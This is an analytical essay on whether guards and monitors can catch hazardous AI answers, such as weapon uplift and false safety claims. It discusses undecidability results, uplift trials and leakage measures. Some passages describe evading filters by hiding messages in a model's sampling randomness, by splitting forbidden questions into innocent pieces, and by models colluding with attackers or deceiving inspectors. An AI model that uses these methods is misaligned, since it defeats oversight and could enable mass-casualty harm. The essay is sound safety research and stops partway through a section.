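# When the dangerous act is an answer: can a mechanical check catch hazardous research results and advice before they are used?

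## How an answer can be a catastrophic action

An informational output is anything an AI system produces that affects the world only through the people or machines that read or run it. Examples include answers to questions, research papers, molecular designs, medical advice and programs that nobody has run yet. Most of these outputs do no harm, but a few could contribute to a disaster even though the system only wrote them.

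Developers and legislators already act on this risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion, according to a law firm's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025). The law itself, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), lists several ways a model might cause such harm, including "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and this assistance can consist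 entirely of text.

A mechanical check is a procedure that gives a verdict by fixed steps, with no fresh human judgement in each case. Such checks work fairly well for some dangerous acts, such as the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The file is so large that a program can detect a theft just by counting the bytes being moved. Payments are similar, because a bank's software has the amount and the destination before the money moves. A program that watches actions as they are about to happen, and can stop them, is called a monitor. In these cases, it can be useful without any theory of what the thief wants.

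A page of text has nothing comparable to count. Two paragraphs of chemistry can be the same length and use mostly the same words, yet differ enormously in what a reader could do with them. Alongside the bandwidth limits, Anthropic introduced a second safeguard: classifiers that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. A guard is a program that reads an output before it is used and either blocks it or passes it. Any harm comes weeks or years later, through somebody the guard's designers have never met.

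### Christiano's oracle

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general model of this danger. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. A catastrophic action is one that could cause such an event. Ordinary machine learning handles such actions badly because it learns from mistakes, and even one mistake of this kind is unacceptable.

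Christiano imagines an agent working through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers can consult an oracle, a judge that labels any transcript as catastrophic or not, including transcripts of situations that never arose. The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, so that we had a right to expect it to handle them. Once the agent is deployed, nobody has time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. We can then measure the agent's performance by its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it collects if it avoids such a failure.

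With unlimited questions to the oracle, one could search every possible environment for one in which the agent behaves catastrophically, train the agent on that transcript with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds none. This procedure provably ends if the agent is a competent learner, but the search takes exponentially long. In practice, a second program has to look for bad cases, and Christiano doubted that this would be enough by itself. Later work, such as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, looks for ways to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe without first finding an input that triggers it.

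All of this assumes that the oracle is right. A person can serve as the oracle for a weak system. But Christiano concedes that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. He therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training, which is a demanding requirement.

The oracle's job is harder when the output is text. The transcript of the car's episode includes the collision, but the transcript of a research assistant's episode ends with the answer, before any harm that follows from it. Extending the transcript and judging by results alone would not help. One commenter on Christiano's proposal observed that if the environment can do anything at all, some environment produces a terrible outcome whatever the agent does, so no agent could pass. The oracle has to judge whether the action was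 knowably bad when the agent took it. For an answer, that means predicting what people will do with it, based on the text and whatever else is known at the time.

### From the page to the harm

Hazardous outputs come in three main kinds. A capability insight is a finding that makes something newly possible or much cheaper. An example is the discovery that an ordinary industrial catalyst does the job of a tightly controlled one, which fits in a sentence. A design, such as the DNA sequence of a toxin, is longer and more specific, and it does nothing until somebody builds it. A misleading conclusion or piece of advice, such as a report that a cancer-causing drug is safe, can cause harm even if everyone who reads it means well, because they only have to believe it.

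Research may produce capability insights even when nobody is looking for a weapon. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a method that searches for coherent research ideas that a scientific community is unlikely to think of. Its authors acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish ideas researchers have overlooked from ideas they avoid for ethical or safety reasons. They apply it only to machine-learning papers, where they judge the risk of recombining published ideas to be low, but still recommend screening the proposals before release.

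Any of these outputs can lead to disaster only if it reaches a reader, the reader acts on it, and the act does harm. Each step can fail, since the reader may not understand the text, may have no laboratory, or may build the thing and find that it doesn't work. The reader may also be a machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that one AI system can now search the literature, generate designs, plan experiments, select materials and control laboratory equipment, which leaves fewer points where a person has to understand the work or agree to it.

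A check could sit at any of three places along this chain. The earliest is when the system writes the text. A check there can use the text and perhaps the request that prompted it. Designers can also limit what the system works from, as *The Alien Space of Science* does.

The next opportunity to catch a dangerous answer comes at delivery, when a guard can check the finished text before it reaches the reader. By then it may be possible to know who is asking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that outside researchers should reach AI scientists doing sensitive work only through monitored connections, with strict identity checks and detailed audits.

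The last place to check is where someone tries to act on the information. The standard example of such a point-of-use check is a DNA supplier screening an order before making the molecule. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends this kind of screening, along with restrictions on purchases by autonomous systems, physical safety interlocks and human authorisation for high-risk experiments.

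It is easier to check for danger when someone acts on an answer, because a supplier looking at an order has much less to guess than a guard judging a paragraph. But by then people have read the text, and nobody can take it back. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that AI scientists that generate knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. A check at the point of use also works only if the act has to go through someone who can stop it. An order for synthetic DNA goes through a supplier, but a doctor who believes a false safety report may simply write the next prescription.

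### Bostrom's information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the standard vocabulary for dangerous knowledge. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and four of his six forms matter most for AI outputs.

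A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without such detail. In Bostrom's example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes learning that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public, because an attacker faces a vast search among possible ways of doing harm, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens it. A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, as when one firm copies how another is organised, or a young person copies a bad role model.

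Some of these forms are easier to check mechanically than others. A program can compare a DNA sequence with a list of known pathogens, but an idea hazard may be a single sentence in ordinary words that matches nothing on any list. With an attention hazard, every statement in the text can pass a check for secret or forbidden content, because the harm comes from which statements were selected. Blocking can even increase the risk. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. A guard that refuses one question and answers related ones gives a similar clue.

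Bostrom has a separate category, development hazard, for progress that creates dangerous capabilities whether or not a particular enemy is waiting to use them. His example is the quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the Manhattan Project. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Bostrom is wary of censorship and thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

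### True or false, harmful or harmless

Bostrom leaves false information out of his typology, remarking that many of the ways it does harm are obvious, as when a drug is wrongly reported to be safe. Any assessment of AI outputs has to consider both true and false information, because the same system may produce dangerous truths and dangerous errors. Whether an output is true is a separate question from whether relying on it causes harm.

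| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| True | A working design for a new pathogen | A correct proof with no dangerous application |
| False | A trusted report that a cancer-causing drug is safe | A weapon recipe that does not work |

"Harmless" in the last cell means only that the recipe does not produce the intended disaster. A failed recipe may still injure the person who tries it, or teach that person something.

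Scientists put a great deal of effort into checking whether results are correct, which protects people from believing false ones, such as a false drug report. But the same kind of check can make a correct weapon design more dangerous. Suppose a hostile group has ten candidate designs for a weapon, exactly one of which works, and can build only one. If it chooses at random, it has a one in ten chance of getting a working weapon. If it can reliably tell which design is correct, it gets a working weapon every time, so the check makes it ten times as likely to succeed.

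*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial of something close to this, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

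Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the notebooks and chat transcripts to see how much those errors mattered. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank and join them. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. Of these, 27 used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. If all 60 had started from a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That is a generous estimate, since the people who chose badly may also have been less skilled at the lab work. Even so, the false answers clearly held some people back. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

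### Uplift depends on the reader

Uplift, the usual measure of how much an output matters, is the probability that a given reader causes harm with the output minus the probability that the same reader causes harm without it.

$$U = P(\text{harm with the output}) - P(\text{harm without it})$$

Suppose a text explains one difficult step in making a weapon, and take three readers who all want to make it. (The figures are invented.)

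| Reader | Without the text | With the text | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained technician, stuck on that step | 1% | 21% | 20 points |
| Novice with no laboratory | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Specialist who already knows the step | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The text is identical in all three rows, so no procedure that examines only the text can output the right number for each reader. A guard can use an average over the likely readers, but the average is misleading here. Suppose one reader in 10,000 is a technician of this kind and everyone else has zero uplift. The average uplift is then 0.002 percentage points, which looks negligible. But a million readers would include 100 such technicians, and the text would add 20 expected cases of harm.

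Some researchers use a ratio instead of the difference used in this definition. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing what people achieve with AI by what they achieve with conventional tools, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar ratio for the chance that a cyberattack succeeds. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks scored on different scales, but near zero they can make tiny changes look huge. If a reader's chance of success rises from zero to one in a million, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems reasonable as a warning, but the difference is better for estimating how much harm to expect.

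AI's help appears to matter more for some readers than others. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 157 participants, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. AI raised the completion rate on their easiest chain of attack steps by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training. Most of their estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant, so the gap is suggestive at best.

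Results also depend on which stage of the work a study measures. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in laboratory work. Part of the difference may be hands-on skill, but some of that skill is much easier to learn than the rest. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

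Law and company policy rely on the same comparison, mostly without numbers. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), in effect treating its uplift as zero. Bostrom's attention hazard gives reason to doubt that assumption, at least when a model picks out the few public facts that matter from the thousands that do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's policy, which sets its danger threshold at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. It notes that the company never specifies how much uplift is material. A mechanical check could not apply the threshold without that figure.

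### The sceptical view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that inspection can work at all for very capable systems. He argues in item 29 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of obstacles, that the outputs of an AGI (an AI with general abilities at or beyond the human level) pass through the real world before they have their consequences. Because the real world is huge and we only partly understand it, he concludes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good".

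Yudkowsky argues that the system considers options we would not think of, and that we could foresee every effect of its plan only if it were much weaker than we are in that domain. It may also choose what to show us in order to deceive us. He compares our position to that of people in the thirteenth century who are shown a correct design for an air conditioner. Even if they inspected the drawing more carefully, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits laws of physics they do not know.

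Yudkowsky argues that people are not on course to solve these problems in time, though he adds that he calls none of them impossible in principle. His argument is also about human inspection, and a mechanical check need not imitate a human inspector, although people still have to decide what it tests for. People disagree about whether checking a result is easier than producing it, and mathematicians have proved limits on what any guard or monitor can decide.

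As an argument against guards, item 29 is weakest in its use of the word "good". A guard does not have to establish that an answer's consequences will be good. It may be enough to let through only answers it can show to be safe and block everything else, including many that would have done no harm. The thirteenth-century inspectors could have kept themselves safe from the air conditioner by refusing to build any machine they did not understand, but they would also have gone without its benefits.

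## What can be proved about programs that judge outputs

Mathematics can help determine how many harmless answers a cautious guard has to block, and the basic tools for this are older than the electronic computer.

A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and answers it correctly in every case. Whether a whole number is prime is decidable, because we can try every possible divisor. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that it is not decidable. If an algorithm could decide it, we could write a program that applies the algorithm to the program's own text and then does the opposite of the verdict, looping for ever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The verdict would be wrong either way, so the algorithm cannot exist.

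### Judging a program by what it does

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to language models. It distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern the characters in an output, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning or effect, such as a ban on instructions for committing a crime. Because language models write programs, a semantic rule such as "no malicious software" requires a guard to judge programs by their behaviour, and no guard can do that correctly for all programs.

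*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives a version of the proof about harm to people. Suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program would harm humans. We could take any program T and write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm if and only if T stops. By running the checker on the new program, we could therefore find out whether T stops, which would solve the halting problem.

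Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a control that stops a superintelligent machine exactly when it is going to do harm. Their argument depends on the machine being able to run any program at all. They acknowledge that engineers prove things about restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, but reply that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. That may be right, but it is a claim about usefulness that no theorem supports. Their theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program. It leaves open whether we can prove a particular program safe, or refuse to run programs we can't prove safe.

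Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers and models, because the computers have limited memory and the models write texts of limited length. They point instead to virus detection, where judging what a program will do remains hard in practice, especially when its author is trying to avoid detection.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when a guard can be right about every output, whether or not the output is a program. Their model has three parts:

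- A generator is a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and returns an output.
- A policy is a set of forbidden outputs.
- A guard is a program that receives the prompt and the output and always finishes, with the verdict "block" or "pass".

A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. An exact guard is both. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything.

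The policy is taken as given. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption. Its framework starts from a yes-or-no test of whether a result is helpful and harmless, though it notes that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what the test should be. So these theorems don't address how to decide which research results are too dangerous to release, which may well be the harder part.

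Amer and colleagues' main theorem is that a generator that can produce every finite string of characters has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids some string. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so we try all combinations of prompt and random choices until one produces the string. The search always ends, because every string is a possible output. We then give the guard that prompt and the string, and its answer is correct because the guard is exact. The search and the guard together decide the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard.

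If a policy is undecidable, every guard for it makes infinitely many mistakes. Suppose a guard made only finitely many. We could list them in a table and add a step that reverses the guard's verdict on any output in the table. The repaired guard would then decide the policy exactly, which is impossible. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

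A bigger or better-trained guard is still a program, so it has the same limit. Random choices do not help either, because any guard that uses them is wrong at least half the time on some output. Building the caution into the model does not remove the limit. If no program can list all the permitted outputs, a model that emits only permitted ones must leave out infinitely many of them.

Blocking infinitely many strings may be less of a problem than it sounds. The theorem covers even strings nobody would want, and the blocked ones could all be too long for any computer to store. The choice of policy also matters, and Amer and colleagues consider several.

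| The policy forbids | Decidable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Any text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | One pass through the text finds the phrase |
| Every false statement of arithmetic, and no true one | No | By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no machine can even list the true statements |
| Every program that would perform a harmful action | No | Rice's theorem, restated for actions |
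| Every message that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to a harmful action | No | The message can contain any program |

Some content is dangerous because it is false and people believe it. No program can block every false statement and allow every true one, even in arithmetic, where each statement is either true or false. Arithmetic with addition alone is an exception because it is decidable. A report that a drug does not cause cancer raises a different problem, because no program can tell from the text alone whether it is true.

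If we run a harmful program in a sealed environment, we will eventually see it do harm, but if the program is safe, we may wait forever without finding out. Amer and colleagues note that this problem goes away if we can calculate a limit on every program's running time from its text, because then we can run each one to the end. A guard could reject any program without such a limit.

### A reader who does exactly as told

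The last row of the table comes closest to a dangerous answer, because the harm happens through a reader. Amer and colleagues call a recipient "instructable" if a mechanical procedure can turn any program into a message that the recipient, given unlimited time and memory, would carry out exactly. No algorithm can always tell which messages would lead such a recipient to do harm, because it could then be used to tell which programs are harmful, and no algorithm can always do that.

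A computer that runs whatever code it receives is fairly close to this recipient, except that its memory is limited. People are very unlike it, because they misread instructions, get bored, run out of money or decide that the plan is a bad idea. Amer and colleagues state that they have not proved a theorem about persuasion, and that an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a document does not automatically count as instructable.

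It is hard to predict what people will do with a paragraph of chemistry because uplift depends on the reader, whom the guard can rarely identify, rather than because of undecidability. Better information about readers could improve the guard's predictions, but nothing could make them exact for an instructable recipient.

### Stopping an action and stopping an answer

Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and, if it finds one, transfers money to a forbidden account. A guard reading the program has to work out whether the conjecture is false. A monitor can ignore the mathematics and stop the program when it tries to make the transfer.

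Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy consisting of a list of harmful actions, there is an exact monitor, which stops a program whenever its next action is on the list and otherwise leaves it alone. No exact guard exists for the same policy. Monitoring is easier because it requires no prediction, but people must list the harmful actions in advance, and the monitor must be able to observe and stop every action. Some programs also use only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and are harmful because of what they write.

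Now suppose the action is delivering a text to a reader, and the policy forbids certain texts. The monitor can detect that a delivery is about to happen and block it, but it has to judge the text to determine whether to block it. If the policy on texts is undecidable, no monitor is exact, because we could use an exact monitor to decide whether the policy forbids any given text by checking whether the monitor would block its delivery.

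A dangerous answer is harder to catch than a forbidden payment, mainly because every answer is the same action to a monitor, "send this text", and a harmless answer differs from a catastrophic one only in its contents.

If the violation is something the reader does later, and a monitor can see and stop that act, we are back in the easier case. A DNA supplier that screens orders is in roughly this position. But an order for DNA is itself a string of letters, so the supplier can be certain only if its rule is one a program can apply, such as "matches a sequence on this list". A rule against any sequence that would turn out to be dangerous raises the problem of judging contents again.

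### Answers of limited length

Every deployed model has a maximum output length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs. For any policy, an exact guard therefore exists in principle, as a table with the correct verdict for each output.

Nobody could write the table, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are 27<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1431</sup>, different texts of 1,000 characters. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the exact guard for that limit. If one could, we could get the verdict on any text by building the guard for its length, and the policy would be decidable. This does not show that any particular guard needs a lot of computation. Some policies may have exact guards that need little, even for quite long texts, but the theorem does not show which policies these are.

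Glukhov and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic result for outputs of limited length. They require a policy that forbids a text to also forbid every encoded version the reader can decode. But every text is an encoded version of every other text under some code, so a guard that knows nothing about which codes the reader knows must forbid everything or permit everything. This does not contradict the result about the table of verdicts, because the table works for a fixed set of forbidden strings, while here the set depends on what the reader can decode.

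I think the theorem proves less than it seems to. Some code turns a soup recipe into a weapon design, but that code already contains the design, so the recipe gives a reader who has the code no uplift. The result is more worrying for general-purpose codes such as ordinary encryption, which are short and work on any text, if the model will apply one when asked. Even then, a guard could block text it cannot read, which would also block some legitimate encrypted material, or it could examine the request as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their impossibility theorem for outputs does not cover guards that examine both.

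### Messages hidden in ordinary text

Blocking unreadable text works only if encoded text looks unreadable, and it may not. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. The obstacle here is computing time, so it can remain even where an exact but very slow filter exists.

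Their construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until the solver has done a set number of computing steps one after another. The classic version uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*, and repeats this *t* times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The sender can make the puzzle quickly because *n* is the product of two secret primes, and someone who knows them can take a shortcut.

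In a small example with the primes 7 and 11, *n* = 77, and the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes, so they can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and get the solution directly from 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. A real puzzle uses primes hundreds of digits long and a huge number of squarings.

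Opening the lock takes a set number of computing steps, so faster hardware opens it sooner. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) reports that one puzzle meant to last until 2034 was solved in 2019. The lock also relies on *n* being hard to factor, as RSA encryption does. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack on lattice-based encryption that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not affect RSA.

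To hide the puzzle, Ball and colleagues use the random numbers that help a language model pick each word. An encrypted message also looks random, so it can replace those numbers. The resulting text looks just like the model's usual writing, but a recipient with the same model can recover the message.

The first result concerns filters that check prompts. A harmful request is hidden inside an innocent-looking one, and reading it requires solving a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter doesn't because it has to run much faster than the model. The result for filters that check outputs is stronger, because it holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. In this case, an imaginary "harmfulness oracle" solves the puzzle and judges the hidden message. The oracle represents the answer's effect on the world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it.

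A terrorist with a laptop could not serve as this oracle, because a puzzle that takes too long for any filter to solve would also take too long for the terrorist, who would be left with an innocent-looking text. The theorem makes more sense if the physical world is the oracle, as when somebody builds a design whose effects would take too much computation to predict, and the effects happen anyway. That could happen, but the construction doesn't show that real designs of this kind exist.

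Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. They also prove versions of their results in which the model and the malicious user share a secret key. These versions need no puzzle and defeat any filter that could run in a reasonable time, but they assume that the model is working with the attacker.

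A filter might instead paraphrase every prompt, which should destroy a message that depends on the exact wording. Ball and colleagues show that if someone can build a watermark (a hidden mark in a text) that survives a certain kind of editing, then harmful prompts can survive it too. They also say that no one can yet build a fully provable watermark, so paraphrasing remains a reasonable defence.

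They conclude from these results that no filter outside a model can make it safe, and that its judgement has to be part of the model itself. That goes further than the theorems, which prove that some models defeat outside filters but not that the models in use do. The 2026 conference version has a milder title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They also ask a good question of anyone who proposes a very powerful filter: if it is as capable as the model and we trust it, why not use it in place of the model? One answer is that a program may be trustworthy because it only judges. Running it for as long as the model on every answer would only double the computing bill, a small expense if it prevents a catastrophe.

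### Harm assembled from permitted answers

Even an exact guard judges outputs one at a time, so a user could get round it by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them afterwards, as Glukhov and colleagues described in 2023. A malicious program may consist entirely of parts that ordinary programs also contain. In the extreme case, a model allowed only two answers can still leak a forbidden text, one binary digit per conversation, if it follows instructions to do so. At eight digits per character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations.

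A user who gets a forbidden answer in pieces has to know how to put them together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model supplying the alphabet has in a sense supplied every forbidden text, but the user learns nothing from it, because anyone who can arrange the letters correctly already knows the text. The danger of supplying the pieces therefore depends on whether the hard part is finding them or assembling them.

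In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure what the pieces give away. Suppose that a would-be attacker is trying to answer a forbidden question. Let *p* be the probability the attacker gives to the correct answer at the start, and *q* the probability after a series of exchanges with the model. The leak is

$$L = q \log \frac{q}{p}$$

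The logarithm measures how far the attacker's belief has moved, and the factor *q* gives more weight to attackers who end up confident. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the probability by nine, as does going from 0.1% to 0.9%. But with natural logarithms, the leak is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, which seems right because the second attacker still has almost no idea.

This measures belief, not uplift, because someone may become certain of the answer and still have no laboratory. Its advantage is that we can add up what an attacker learns from many answers, none of which would be objectionable alone.

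Glukhov and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A small language model, acting as the attacker, broke each question into innocent-looking ones, put these to a larger model behind a filter, and combined the replies. In biology, the average leak was 0.95 with one attacking model and 0.59 with another. A standard method of tricking the larger model into answering directly leaked about half as much (0.43 and 0.28). Splitting the questions also set off fewer of the filter's alarms. The gap in leakage was smaller in chemistry, and for one of the two attackers it could easily have been chance. I would not read much into the exact figures, because the test used small models from 2024 and exam questions rather than laboratory work. But the results do show that checking each answer separately can miss most of the leaked information.

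If a guard ensures that no single answer leaks more than ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε in total, plus a term for the dependence between answers, which is zero in favourable cases. One simple way to enforce the per-answer limit is to give the real answer with probability ε divided by the largest leak an unguarded answer could cause, and otherwise return nothing.

The rule severely limits how often the guard can answer. Suppose the worst possible leak from one answer is 0.5, and we want 100 answers together to leak no more than that. Each answer may then leak 0.005 on average, so the guard can reply only 1% of the time. Honest users are refused just as often, so they lose 99% of the benefit wherever the rule applies. A provider could apply it only to a few dangerous subjects, or keep a running total for each customer. But if attackers can keep starting new conversations, the method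 has to work without a memory of earlier ones. Nobody knows the worst possible leak for real questions about pathogens, either.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every method that limits leaks must cause some loss of this kind. The size of the loss depends on how much the information honest users want overlaps with the information attackers want. For dual-use research, the overlap may be nearly complete.

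### How much the remaining errors cost

Amer and colleagues prove that a guard's average error can be made as small as we like, so none of these theorems implies that guards are usually wrong. For any pattern of use, some finite collection of outputs accounts for 99.9% of it. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this collection and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. But somebody has to sort the collection correctly into permitted and forbidden outputs. This may be feasible for short answers that keep recurring. Research papers hardly ever repeat word for word, so for them the collection would be astronomically large.

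A low average error is also less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers do not choose their questions at random. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the damage. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the loss that follows. If no other use has a negative loss, then

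$$\text{expected loss per use} \geq \alpha \sigma \lambda$$

In an example with invented figures, a service handles a billion requests a day, 100 of them from people trying to cause a disaster. The guard lets through one in 1,000 of these. One in 1,000 of the answers that get through contributes to a disaster costing $1 billion, so the average loss per answer let through is $1 million.

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$0.0001$$

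Even with a guard that lets through a dangerous answer only once in 10 billion requests, a hundredth of a cent per request adds up to $36.5 million a year at a billion requests a day.

If the attackers discover a trick that always works, the expected loss rises a thousandfold, to $36.5 billion a year, or about three disasters a month. Yet the guard still passes a dangerous answer in only one request in 10 million, and a test on ordinary traffic would probably not reveal the problem. Even without such a trick, an attacker with a one in 1,000 chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

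The bound applies equally to simple policies and does not depend on undecidability. If a guard is sound, σ and the bound are both zero, but a guard that has defeated every attacker so far may still be unsound. The calculation omits the harm of blocking useful answers. Amer and colleagues point out that a cautious guard could withhold a warning or remedy that people need, so we cannot assume that blocking is always safe.

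They advise rule writers to specify an acceptable error rate for a given pattern of use and type of adversary, instead of demanding that a system never produce a kind of content defined by its meaning or effect. In the example, "one dangerous answer in 10 million requests" would be a useless standard, because the guard meets it even when every attack succeeds. A limit on σ, measured against people trying hard to break the guard, would detect the failure.

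Such a limit would need regular retesting because attackers keep learning. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating defenses after each discovery, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

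## Lists and trained classifiers for known hazards

Once people have described a hazard, a guard can check texts against that description. Governments have long used lists of secret or restricted subjects. AI companies now use trained classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Undecidability is a minor worry for both methods because nobody expects either to be exact. Their error rates in practice and the amount of work they leave to human reviewers matter more.

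### Secret from the moment of creation

The broadest subject rule in American law covers nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, while most other government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The government reads the Act to mean that a physicist who works out a weapon design at home from public textbooks has created classified information.

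The rule determines a text's legal status mechanically if we know what the text is about. That subject can be hard to identify, because ordinary physics books also discuss fission. Reviewers at the Department of Energy therefore use detailed guides that specify which facts remain secret.

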